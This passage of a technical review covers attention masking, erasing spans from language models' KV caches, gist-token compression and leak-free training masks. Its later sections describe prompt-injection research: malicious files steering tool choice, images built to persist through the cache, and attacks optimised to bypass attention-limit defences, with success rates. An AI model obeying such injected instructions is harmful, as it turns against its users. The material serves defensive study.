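Masking raised the estimates by 5.4 to 5.8 bits per token, or 5.5 to 5.9 according to the paper's text. Goodall and colleagues attribute the increase to position, because the masked premises still take up space and push the claim later in the sequence.

This explanation seems doubtful. When both premises are available, neither method hides anything from the claim, yet the estimates still differ by 5.4 bits, so most of the difference must come from the baseline. With both premises masked, the model predicted the claim far worse than when the claim stood alone. Attention in Llama models depends on the distance between tokens, not on their absolute positions, so moving a claim that cannot attend to anything before it should make almost no difference. The mask may have caused the worse prediction by also hiding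 the first position or a marker at the start of the text. Repeating the experiment with that position unmasked would test this.

Goodall and colleagues also estimated *synergy*, which their main measure defines as the information that both premises together provide beyond what the better one provides alone. The baseline cancels out of this calculation, but masking still changed the average from +0.32 to −0.09 bits and reversed the sign in 59% of cases. Another difference between the methods may matter here, since the premises could not attend to each other in the masked version. In the version with deletion, the second premise could attend to the first when both were present, so its tokens could combine information from both, which the claim could then attend to.

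Goodall and colleagues prefer masking for conversations because deleting a speaker's messages would change the vectors of all later messages. That is a good reason if they want to measure only the direct effect, but the total effect includes those changes.

They also argue that the inflation cannot occur in their conversation experiments, because the texts are equally long with and without the mask. This holds if position causes the inflation, but not if hiding the first position does, since that would affect only the masked run. In their persuasion data, the estimated influence was 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 in the other direction. If the persuader spoke first and no start marker came before the text, hiding the persuader's early messages would also have hidden the first position. Some of the difference could then be an artefact.

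### Controls for a sound experiment

A control should disturb the model as much as the real block does without removing the information under study. The simplest control blocks a random span of the same length, as Abhinandan and colleagues did. But one span may receive much more attention than another of the same length, so blocking it may disturb the model more. A better control also matches the amount of attention blocked and treats the first position the same way as the real block does.

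Sometimes there is no span of the right size. The prompts that Abhinandan and colleagues measured had on average 2,305 picture tokens and only 65 text tokens, so no stretch of text could match the picture in size. Comparing the two prompt orders avoids this problem because the blocks were equally large in both. Blocking the picture lowered accuracy only when the question came first, so the size of the block alone cannot explain the drop.

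The control must also cover the same layers as the block, because the same disturbance can do more harm at one depth than at another. *Deneb-Vritra* argues that a knockout changes the computation rather than the input, so its controls should block other kinds of edges in the same layers. The study blocks the markers' attention to an option's name in one run, and to its description, the question or the other options in other runs.

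Bogdan and colleagues show how much a matched control can change the interpretation of a result. They disabled 512 of their model's 1,920 attention heads, choosing those that focus most strongly on a few earlier sentences, and accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7%, a drop of 36 points. Disabling the same number of other heads in each layer lowered accuracy to 37.3%, a drop of 27 points. Only about ten of the 36 points are therefore specific to the selected heads. This figure is approximate because the two groups overlapped in some late layers.

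Deleting the span shows how well the model does without the information when nothing else interferes. Suppose accuracy is 90% with the span, 55% after deletion and 52% under a full block. The block then seems to do little beyond removing the information. If accuracy under the full block is 30% instead, most of the extra 25-point loss is probably damage from the mask. If deleting the span would leave nonsense, replacing it with neutral text of the same length gives a better baseline.

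The result also depends on the choice of test questions. *Direct or Mediated?* recommends using mainly examples that the model reliably solves without a block, because a change from one wrong answer to another is hard to interpret. But if every answer is correct before the block, accuracy can only fall, and almost any disturbance will remove lucky guesses, so the control has to use the same examples. Abhinandan and colleagues chose the 250 items for their block without regard to whether the model answered them correctly. Answers in such a sample can change from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, but the sample includes many questions the model could not answer even without the block.

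## What remains if a span is removed after the model has read it?

A full block works because the mask is in place from the first token. Outside experiments, people often need to remove a span after the model has read it. A document from a search may turn out to be outdated, or a file that an assistant has loaded may contain malicious instructions. By then, the KV cache holds entries for later tokens that the model computed with the span visible. Deleting the span's own keys and values doesn't change those entries.

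### A valid prefix and a contaminated suffix

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, divide the context x into a prefix p, the span to erase e and a suffix s, where ⊕ joins pieces of text:

x = p ⊕ e ⊕ s

After the erasure, the model should behave as if it had processed only p ⊕ s. The prefix's part of the cache is still valid, because the causal mask prevented every token in p from attending to e. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) changed a value in a prompt and found exactly zero difference in the cached keys and values of everything before it. The suffix's part is contaminated, because every token in s could attend to e.

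Hiding the span at this stage has the same effect as blocking every new token from attending to it directly, while the suffix tokens still relay its influence. In the three-position example, the final position ends at 0.25 whether the direct edge is blocked from the start or the span is hidden once the relay is in the cache, because the relay's values don't depend on the final position.

Exact erasure keeps the prefix cache and processes the suffix again without the span. Suppose a context has 10,000 tokens and the span is at positions 1,001 to 1,200. The suffix then has 8,800 tokens, so removing 200 tokens means recomputing 44 times as many. Each recomputed token attends to the prefix and to the suffix up to its own position. Every head in every layer therefore computes

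8,800 × 1,000 + (8,800 × 8,801)/2 ≈ 47.5 million

attention scores. Processing the whole edited text from scratch would take 48.0 million, so the valid prefix saves only about 1% of the attention scores, although it saves about 10% of the feed-forward work. Recomputing also does not remove anything that the model has already written about the span.

### How much late masking leaves behind

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) measured the traces with 600 sets of facts that change partway through the text. One set says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then says that Stanton is the creator, which changes the answer to "Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?" from Dark Horse Comics to Pixar.

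The researchers tested three ways of hiding the outdated record, which names Mignola as the creator. The first masked the record after the model had processed the whole text. The second rebuilt the later part of the cache with the record hidden and all positions unchanged, which amounts to a full block. The third compacted the cache by removing the record's entries and moving the later ones up without recomputing their content. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

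| | Current: masked | Current: rebuilt | Current: compacted | Historical: masked | Historical: rebuilt | Historical: compacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3 | 93.7 | 84.8 | 74.0 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.3 | 69.7 | 66.8 | 80.2 | 60.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 44.8 | 82.2 |

With nothing hidden, the models answered 86–97% of the historical questions correctly. The drop in accuracy from late masking was only 22–28% of the drop from rebuilding, so most of the record's influence on these answers survived in the later entries. Compacting changed little, which rules out the shift in position as the main cause. After rebuilding, the models still answered 33–60% of the questions correctly. In 520 of the 600 cases, the historical answer still appears in the visible text, and a model can sometimes pick it without the missing link, so the remaining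 accuracy is not a sign of a leak.

The traces help models answer questions about the past but make them less accurate on questions about the present. Rebuilding raised accuracy on questions about the present by 7 to 12 points in the two Qwen models, while the smaller gain in Llama could be due to chance.

In another test, the new record lists a duration of 18 and contains an instruction to use the unit from the earlier record. After the researchers masked the earlier record, Qwen3-32B still gave the complete answer in 36 of 60 cases. When they deleted the record and recomputed the cache, it did so in only 3. The model must have taken the unit mostly from the traces, since the rest of the text was the same in both runs.

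### Where a model stores its conclusions

A trace can be a copy of something in the span or the result of a computation that used it. Li tested this with prompts for a customer-support assistant. A line near the top gives the customer's role as verified administrator. Under a rule below it, the assistant must not refund suspended users and must pass their requests to a human. The customer then asks for a refund. After the model had processed the prompt, Li changed the role to suspended user and updated different parts of the cache.

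The measure, called *decision recovery*, is 0 if the model acts on the old role and 1 if it acts like a model that saw only the new one. Updating the role's own keys and values gave a recovery of −0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B. On a similar task, the same update gave 0.01 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.14 in Mistral-7B. Recomputing everything after the role gave 1.

Li then kept the role the same and changed one word in the rule, so that the opposite action became correct. Copying the cache entries for the tokens after that word into the other run transferred the whole decision, but copying the entries for the changed word transferred none of it. The later entries had therefore stored the outcome of applying the rule, not just the role.

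In Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, much of this decision was stored at a few positions, such as the punctuation at the end of a rule and the words of the final instruction. Copying the eight most influential positions recovered 0.74–0.79 of the decision, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random ones. In Gemma and Mistral, eight random positions recovered about half, so the decision seems to be more widely spread in those models, at least on the task Li used for them.

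Li attributes under 1% of the decision to the role itself. Like the effect of a direct block, this figure depends on what the relays contain, and here they contained a finished conclusion. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before deciding, updating the role alone was enough, because the reasoning tokens could attend to the new role and work out the decision again. In one recorded case this took 926 tokens of reasoning, compared with 249 for a model that had seen only the new role. Updating the role's entries also had a partial effect (0.25–0.63) when the question only asked for a stated value, which left little to work out in advance.

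### Adding a correction

The reliable repair that needs the least computation in Li's tests keeps the old cache unchanged and adds a line near the end of the prompt, stating that the role has changed and that the new value overrides the old one. The table compares this repair with others on eight tasks, using Qwen3-8B without written reasoning. One of the others adapts *CacheBlend* (2024), which combines separately computed caches and recomputes the tokens whose keys and values deviate most from those of a full recomputation.

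| Repair | Probability of the correct decision | Share of the prompt computed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00 | 0% |
| update the role's entries | 0.00 | 0.6% |
| recompute the most deviant tokens | 0.13 | 14.5% |
| add a correction | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| update the role's entries and add a correction | 1.00 | 12.6% |
| process the whole prompt again | 1.00 | 100% |

On these tasks, a model given a correction decides as well as one that never saw the old role. Stating only the new value worked about as well as an explicit override, but telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability of the safe decision to 0.81.

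Corrections also kept working when repeated over longer conversations. Li changed a value on each of 28 turns, adding a correction each time without recomputing the old entries. The next-token scores stayed close to those of a model that reprocessed the same text from the start, corrections included, and the gap did not grow over the conversation.

A correction must supply a new value, which outweighs the old information without removing it. If a span is simply wrong or malicious, with no new value to supply, the added line can only tell the model to ignore the span. In tests by Li and colleagues, this was much less reliable than a correction.

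### Replacing the span's entries with learned ones

KVEraser, the method that Li and colleagues propose, leaves the contaminated suffix in place and tries to cancel its effect. It works in four steps:

1. Keep the prefix cache.
2. Process the span again with a small trained add-on switched on. This produces new keys and values for the span's positions.
3. Put them in place of the span's old entries and leave the suffix cache as it is.
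4. Switch the add-on off and let the model continue normally.

In the 10,000-token example, this means processing 200 tokens instead of 8,800, and computing about 216 times fewer attention scores.

The example with three positions shows how such a replacement can work. When the second layer begins, the relay holds 0.5 from the span. Replacing the span's entry with 0 in the first layer and −0.5 in the second makes the final position take the mean of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it stays at 0, as under a full block. The cancellation is exact because all the weights are equal. In a trained model, the weights depend on the query, so a single replacement has to offset the traces for every question that might follow.

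The add-on has about 0.6% as many trainable parameters as the model. Li and colleagues had the unchanged model continue the clean text p ⊕ s, then trained the add-on to make the same continuation likely from the edited cache. They trained it first on 80,000 Wikipedia texts, each with an inserted passage that a search had picked for similarity to the text, then on about 11,500 examples closer to the intended tasks.

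In a controlled test, researchers gave a model two sentences with different numbers for the same random name, erased the earlier sentence, and asked for the number. With KVEraser, Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the right answer every time, in contexts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the researchers instead deleted the sentence's entries and shifted the suffix, it was right at most 3% of the time. A wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the erased number survived. When Qwen3-8B failed the same test after a deletion, it often gave the remaining number along with others that were in neither sentence. The deletion had apparently disrupted the model's ability to pick out the right text.

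Two other tests measure the surviving influence more directly. The first uses 822 questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly from a long document but incorrectly after the researchers inserted a misleading passage. The second uses 100 cases in which the model chose the wrong tool because of a malicious file but otherwise chose correctly. On both tests, a model that never saw the span would score 100%, and a model whose cache was left untouched would score 0%. The percentages below are calculated from the failure counts that Li and colleagues report.

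| Repair | Questions | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| delete the span's entries and shift the suffix | 60% | 28% |
| tell the model to ignore the span | 24% | 62% |
| recompute the first part of the suffix (15%) | 80% | 42% |
| recompute 15% near the end of the suffix | 60% | 55% |
| KVEraser | 89% | 86% |

KVEraser comes closest to the clean model on both tests, but most of the remaining gap comes from the erased span's influence. The model relied on the erased passage in about half of its 94 wrong answers, and all 14 wrong tools it chose were ones the malicious file named. Exact erasure closed the gap but took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long on the question test and 10.7 times as long on the tool test.

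The method also requires the span's location, and Li and colleagues tested it only on a single continuous span. Accuracy on a sample of questions fell only slightly when spans were longer than those in training, from 80.4% at 100 tokens to 77.8% at 1,000.

### Recomputing only part of the suffix

Recomputing 15% of the suffix helped only somewhat in these tests because the researchers chose the tokens by position. In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose them according to the next question. Their method deletes the span's entries and corrects the suffix's positions. It then scores each suffix token by how closely its starting vector matches a word in the question. Finally, it groups the suffix into sentences and other short units, ranks each unit by its four best tokens and recomputes whole units until it reaches a fixed budget. In the 10,000-token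 example, a budget of 2% allows the method to recompute 176 tokens.

Yu and colleagues used the test with two numbers, on 96 cases per model. At a budget of 2%, five models gave the right answer in 89.6–100% of cases. Qwen3-8B had the lowest score, 89.6%. On that model, they also tested other ways of choosing what to recompute, using the same budget and relevance scores. Accuracy was only 7.3% when they recomputed the highest-scoring individual tokens and 75.0% when they recomputed the highest-scoring continuous stretch.

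This may be because a recomputed token still attends to the contaminated tokens around it, and recomputing its neighbours too leaves fewer of those. Li's results also suggest that recomputing only a few high-scoring tokens is unreliable. Recomputing the role and the four most influential later tokens was enough in Qwen3-8B, but in Qwen3-4B even 64 later tokens were too few.

The method also worked on ordinary questions. Yu and colleagues took 400 questions that require combining facts from several passages, inserted an irrelevant passage at three places, and then deleted it. With a budget of 5%, accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of a complete rebuild in both models they tested, and answering was 1.16 to 1.43 times faster. The timings behind this modest speedup include writing the answer, which the repair cannot shorten.

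This repair is specific to one question. A different question may depend on parts of the suffix that are still contaminated, and so may require another repair. The tests also measure only whether the model answers correctly, not whether someone could still extract the deleted information. Yu and colleagues warn that a repaired cache may retain this information and that good answers do not prove erasure. The same caution applies to KVEraser, which leaves every suffix entry unchanged, and to adding a correction, which leaves even the original span in the cache.

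### When the cache holds more than the words

Some systems keep the traces by design. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. In the training data, a block averages about 1,150 tokens and its summary 194. Once the summary is complete, the system deletes the block from the cache but keeps the summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block.

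To test whether these entries hold more than the summary's words, the researchers discarded the cache after each summary and recomputed it from the problem and the summaries alone. The summary's words stayed the same, but its new entries could not contain anything else from the block. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of a model based on Qwen3-8B fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

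The first figure is an average over 64 attempts per problem and the second over only eight, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The model had learned to work with summaries whose entries were computed while the block was visible, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar entries in the rebuilt cache rather than from missing information.

A second experiment shows directly that a summary's cached entries hold information that its text does not. Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit code into the second block of a solution and trained a small network to predict the digits from a summary's cached entries. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right. Using the entries for the second block's summary, the network got 65% right for the 8-billion-parameter model and 71% for a 32-billion-parameter model, although the summary's text had nothing to do with the code.

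The system deleted the second block before the model wrote the third summary, but the network still predicted 26.7% and 23.0% of the digits correctly from the third summary's entries. The information must have reached them through the second summary's entries. Predictions from the first summary, which came before the code, were at chance. In a small four-layer model, traces were still detectable seven blocks later. If a network can predict the digits, the information is present, but the model may not use it.

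*Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) shows that such traces can change an answer much later. The researchers used images designed to make Qwen3-VL-8B give a particular reply to a later question. Images designed to work while visible had no effect once they were masked, but images designed to outlast their removal often still worked. The table shows the results for different ways of removing them.

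| When the image becomes unreadable | What else the model loses | Replies still influenced |
|---|---|---|
| when the later question arrives | nothing | about 40–90% |
| after the first exchange | nothing | about 40–90% |
| after the model has summarised the conversation | the conversation before the summary | 89% |
| after the first exchange, before the summary | the conversation before the summary | 70% |

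The range in the first two rows depends on which reply the image was meant to produce. The last two figures are on the high side because the researchers made three versions of each image and counted only the most successful one. For both figures, the system kept the summary's original cache entries. The researchers also counted a conversation as a failure if the intended reply appeared in the summary or in any earlier answer, so in the conversations counted as successes, the model could not have copied the reply from there.

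To confirm that the influence came from the cache, Dobre and colleagues took conversations in which the altered image still had an effect after masking, and rebuilt the cache with the same words but the original image. The model then never gave the reply that the altered image was designed to produce. They also took conversations produced with the original image and built the cache with the altered one. The model then gave that reply in 57% of cases for images designed for masking when the question arrived, and in 92% for images designed for masking after the first exchange.

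## How do trained masks close every route, or leave only a chosen one?

Traces of a span form in the KV cache because later tokens can read the span while the model processes it. A mask applied during training can prevent these traces. A leak does more harm during training than in an experiment, because training strengthens whatever helps the model predict. The training texts already contain the words the model has to predict, so if even a faint route leads from a word to the position that predicts it, the model can learn to copy the word and will learn little else.

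### When a word can reach its own prediction

The causal mask prevents such copying because each position predicts the next word and can reach only itself and earlier words. The problem arises when a model should use the words on both sides of a gap. In the 2018 paper that introduced the language model BERT, Devlin, Chang and colleagues pointed out that with attention in both directions, each word could indirectly "see itself" in a model with several layers, which would make predicting it trivial.

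Even if a position can't attend to itself, it can receive its own word back through other positions. Suppose a model reads three words, and each position attends only to the other two. Suppose also that the model has no residual stream, since a residual stream would keep each word at its position anyway. To follow the first word, we start with 1 at the first position and 0 at the other two, and at each layer every position takes the mean of the two positions it can read. After one layer, the first position holds 0 and the others hold 0.5 each. After two layers, the first position holds 0.5, because the other two positions both read the first word in the first layer.

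BERT's training instead removes most of the target tokens from the input, usually by replacing each with a placeholder. Only 15% of the tokens are targets, so the model isn't trained to predict most of each text.

XLNet (2019) keeps the words in the input but gives each position two vectors. One holds the word, and the other, which the model uses to make the prediction, holds only the position. For each training text, the method draws a random order of the words. A word's own vector may attend to itself and the words before it in that order, while the predicting vector may attend only to the words before it. If the order is third, first, second, the model predicts the first word from the third, whose vector has attended only to itself. Because the order changes from text to text, the model learns to use words on either side.

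Two vectors are not enough without the order. If all the word vectors could read each other, the third word's vector would contain information about the first word, and the prediction could use it.

### A rule that holds at any depth

A mask is *transitive* if, whenever C may read B and B may read A, C may also read A directly. Adding more layers then opens no new routes, so the permissions for one layer already determine which positions can reach which. Li and Guo call such a mask *dense*. To show that a target word cannot leak, we only need to check that the predicting position may not read it directly.

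The causal mask is transitive, because any word that comes before an earlier word is also earlier. The mask for the three words is not transitive, because the first position can attend to the second and the second can attend to the first, but the first cannot attend to itself.

A mask can also be safe without being transitive. Sliding-window attention, for example, lets information travel further than any single read, but only from earlier words to later ones. We have to compute the final table for such a mask before we can rule out a leak. Li and Guo therefore design a transitive mask first, then let a designer remove permissions as long as the same positions can still reach each other through enough layers.

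### Building a mask from small tasks

Their method merges separate prediction tasks so that one pass through the model trains all of them. One of their two designs, Block Two-Stream Attention, is for models that generate several words at once. Suppose a text has six words in three blocks of two. The first task is to predict block 2 from block 1, and the second is to predict block 3 from blocks 1 and 2. In each task, the model makes its predictions at two placeholders that follow the known words.

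Running the tasks separately would compute block 1 twice. Li and Guo merge two parts of different tasks if the parts have the same input and can read the same content. Block 1 qualifies because it reads only itself in both tasks. The two pairs of placeholders do not, because one pair follows one block and the other follows two. The merged input therefore contains block 1, block 2 and both pairs of placeholders. It can leave out block 3, because no task needs to read it.

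| Reader | Block 1 | Block 2 | Placeholders for block 2 | Placeholders for block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| block 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| block 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| placeholders for block 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| placeholders for block 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |

This mask is transitive. The placeholders for block 3 can read block 2, which can read block 1, and they can also read block 1 directly. The placeholders for block 2 can reach only block 1 and each other, so they cannot reach their answer, however many layers the model has.

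Letting block 1 also read block 2, as it could in BERT, would be enough to break this. The placeholders for block 2 still couldn't read block 2 directly, but they could read block 1, which would contain information from block 2 after the first layer. The answer would then reach them in the second layer.

Merging saves a lot of computation in longer texts. With 100 blocks, separate tasks would process 5,049 blocks in total, while the merged version processes 198, which is still almost twice the original length.

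Li and Guo's other design, Butterfly Attention, predicts every word from the words on both sides. Its input has one copy of the text in which words attend only leftwards, another in which they attend only rightwards, and a row of placeholders. Each word's placeholder attends to the first copy up to the word before it and to the second copy from the word after it. Neither part contains the word itself, so every word can be a target, unlike in BERT. However, the input is almost three times as long, and information from the two sides is combined only at the placeholders. Li and Guo trained no models with either mask, so it is unknown whether the designs improve on existing ones.

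Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation*, trained models with a related mask. They insert groups of placeholders at varying points in a text. The real words do not attend to any placeholders, and each placeholder attends to the real words before it and the earlier placeholders in its own group. The answers come right after the placeholders, so the causal mask hides the answers from them. The real words keep the position numbers they would have without the placeholders.

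Even after the leak is closed, the predicted words may still not fit together. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned from two sentences, one about a zookeeper feeding bamboo to a panda and the other about a zookeeper feeding meat to a lion. If the model chooses the animal and the food independently, half of its sentences will pair an animal with the wrong food. The researchers therefore use a copy of the original model to score each group of predicted words as a sequence. Compared with predicting one word at a time, the resulting models generated text more than three times as fast on a set of school mathematics problems, with a drop in accuracy of less than 5%.

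### Blocks that cannot see the future

In *InterCMDM*, Yu and Fujiwara (2026) present a model that generates the movements of two people from a description, 12 frames at a time. They also state a general lemma for masks with blocks. If no token can attend to a later block, each token depends only on its own block and earlier ones, however many layers the model has. The proof goes layer by layer, like the one for the full block.

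One of the masks in *InterCMDM* does not meet the lemma's conditions, and it leaves an indirect route open. The mask is used to generate one person's reaction to another person's movements, which the model is given in full. The reacting person's tokens may read all of the other person's movements, including later blocks. In the default version, the other person's tokens may also read the reaction up to their own block. In one layer, the other person's tokens in block 5 can therefore read the reaction in block 5. In the next layer, the reaction in block 1 can read those tokens and receive information about its own future, which the mask stops it from reading directly.

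A one-way version of the mask closes this route by stopping the other person's tokens from attending to the reaction. Yu and Fujiwara compared the two versions, using each as the only mask in training. An automatic test matched the generated movements to the right description in 45.1% of cases with the default mask and 45.0% with the one-way mask, so the leak apparently made little difference. It reveals later movements only with noise added, so the model may have had little to gain from it.

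### A leak that attention does not cause

A transitive attention mask does not stop information from leaking if another operation moves it between positions. *Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models* (Nawrot, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in Hourglass, a model that merges neighbouring tokens to save computation. Most of its layers process one vector per group of k tokens. The model then expands these vectors to predict individual tokens.

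Language models normally shift their input by one place, so that the position that predicts a token holds the token before it. With groups of three, this is not enough:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| tokens to predict | x₁ x₂ x₃ | x₄ x₅ x₆ |
| input shifted by one place | – x₁ x₂ | x₃ x₄ x₅ |
| input shifted by two more places | – – – | x₁ x₂ x₃ |

After the usual shift, the first merged vector contains x₁ and x₂, and the model uses that same vector to predict x₁ and x₂. The answers therefore leak even if every attention layer has a correct causal mask. A swap test would find the leak, because changing x₁ would change the model's prediction of x₁. Shifting the input by a further k − 1 places, here two, removes the leak, and Nawrot and colleagues prove that no smaller shift is enough.

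In the safe version, the merged vectors contain nothing after x₃ when the model predicts x₆, so the model needs some layers that process individual tokens to supply x₄ and x₅. On a benchmark of Wikipedia text, Hourglass scored 1.460 bits per character (lower is better) without such layers, 1.171 with one before the merging and one after the expansion, and 1.128 with two in each place.

### Leaving one route open

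Other masks break the transitive rule on purpose, so that a long passage can influence later text only through a few chosen relays. According to the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), Mu and colleagues introduced *gist tokens* in 2023 to compress an instruction into a small set of reusable cache entries. The gist tokens come after the instruction and can attend to it. All later text can attend to the gist tokens but not to the instruction.

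This mask stops every later token except the gist tokens from reading the instruction. Every route from the instruction passes through the gist tokens, so training pushes the model to store in them whatever it will need later. Once the model has processed them, deleting the instruction from the cache doesn't affect later tokens, because they couldn't read it. If ten gist tokens replace an instruction of 1,000 tokens, its part of the cache shrinks to 1% of its size. The summaries in MEMENTO work similarly, but they consist of readable words.

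*GistRank* (2026) applies the idea to search results. The model processes each passage separately with the query, followed by a fixed number of gist tokens, and a mask forces the information needed for ranking through those tokens. The model then compares all the passages using only their gist tokens. With four gist tokens each, 50 passages would take up 200 positions at that stage.

For continuous text, *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025) puts gist tokens at the end of every sentence. Both ordinary and gist tokens can attend to the earlier part of their own sentence and to the gist tokens of previous sentences, so a gist token can combine its own sentence with what earlier gist tokens hold. The model is trained only on next-word prediction, with no separate task of reconstructing the text.

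Here too, information from an earlier sentence can arrive only through gist tokens. Other designs let each token read a window of recent words as well as the gist tokens for distant text. If the window moves with each token, ordinary words can relay information from further back, as in sliding-window attention, and some of it bypasses the gist tokens. Limiting the window to a sentence or another fixed block prevents this.

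### What compression loses

The small number of relays limits how much can get through. *UniGist* (2025) describes loss of detail as the typical failure of gist compression. Kaduri and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary instruction tokens, which kept the type of scene in a photograph much better than its colours.

Part of the loss comes from how models use their relays. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) measured where gist tokens attend while they compress a text and found that their attention patterns were highly correlated. Many gist tokens drew on the same parts of the text and held redundant information, while other parts received little attention from any of them. Standard attention has no mechanism for dividing a text among gist tokens, so adding more of them may help less than their number suggests.

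*Fix the Structural Bottleneck* also trained a compressor on the vectors from one layer at a time. Many layers provided useful information, but the last layer gave the worst results, so a single vector from the end of the network is a poor summary. This fits with *UniGist*, which reports that the most effective designs keep the gist tokens' keys and values from every layer.

*Simplified Sparse Attention via Gist Tokens* (2026) keeps the original text and uses the gist tokens as an index for recovering lost details. For each new word, the model takes the dot product of its current query with the key of every gist token to estimate how relevant each section of the text is. It can then read the most relevant sections directly. This restores access to details, but the gist tokens are no longer the only route.

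### Limiting attention to untrusted text

Two recent defences use attention limits against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other outside text that a model reads. An effective limit must also cover relays, such as the tokens of a user's question that follows a malicious document.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, label every token as coming from the system prompt, the model's own output, the user or untrusted outside text. A table holds one number for each combination of reader and source, and the model adds this number to the attention score in every layer and head. When training against injections begins, the number is strongly negative where the model's output or the user's text reads untrusted text. The restriction on the model's output limits direct reads, and the one on the user's text limits relays, which is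 the reason Zhang and colleagues give for it.

The design resembles a full block but does not guarantee isolation. The numbers are finite, so some attention always gets through. A value of −5, for example, would leave an untrusted token with 0.7% of its weight before the softmax rescales the weights. Training can also change the numbers. Another passage in the paper describes only the model's own reads as strongly suppressed, which would leave the user's tokens able to act as relays. Tokens labelled as system prompt have no restriction, because the system prompt normally comes before any untrusted text. A later message with that label could therefore relay an attack.

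The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B. The middle column shows results for a model that received the same training against injections but without the labels and attention limits.

| Test | No defence | Training only | Training with attention limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| attacks like those in training | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
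| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GCG, optimised against the model | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| NeuExe, optimised against the model | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

Training alone stops most attacks, and the attention limits help mainly with unfamiliar ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limits from the fully trained model, 68–90% of attacks succeeded in the first four tests, far more than against the original model. The trained model evidently had not learned to resist injections without the limits.

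These results look better than a real application could expect, because the labels already identify the attack. In the training data and the first test, the researchers labelled only the injected instruction as untrusted and the document around it as trusted. An application usually knows only that the whole document came from outside. Labelling all of it as untrusted would also suppress the useful content, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

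In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to keep the document usable by treating each attention head differently. Their method learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each head and each combination of reader and source, and multiplies the attention weights by it before rescaling them. If a head divides its attention equally between a user's request and an injected instruction, gates of 1 and 0.1 change the split to 91% and 9%. The method leaves the rest of the model unchanged and trains only 46,080 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B.

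The gates apply to every reader, so they affect relays as well as the token that produces the answer. But a gate can never reach exactly 0, and a minority of heads learned to attend more to untrusted text. Both the direct edges and the indirect routes therefore stay open, and the defence relies on changing which heads use them.

Shilov and colleagues also tested a uniform limit, which reduces the weight of untrusted tokens by the same factor in every head. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-20B on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to complete tasks while an attacker tries to redirect it.

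| Weight of untrusted tokens | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 24% in every head | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| 9% in every head | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| 4% in every head | 22.6% | under 0.4% |
| learned for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |

A uniform limit strong enough to stop nearly all attacks also stops the model from doing most of its work. Part of this loss may occur because the limit also restricts attention among untrusted tokens, which a full block does not. The learned gates avoid most of the loss on this benchmark, but on another, AgentDyn, they lowered the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed when not under attack from 33.7% to 18.3%.

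For a harder test, the researchers trained other language models to write injections that work against a particular target. The best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the original GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against a version fine-tuned with the SecAlign defence, and 10% against the version with gates. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. The attacker that reached 10% had trained against SecAlign. The one that trained against the gates reached only 3%, probably because it succeeded too rarely during training to learn much, so a better-trained attacker might succeed more often.

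An attacker with full access to the model's parameters can still bypass the gates. Shilov and colleagues designed an attack to do this and ran it on two sets of 100 cases. It needed about three times as much computation as attacking the original model, but eventually succeeded in half of the cases in each set.
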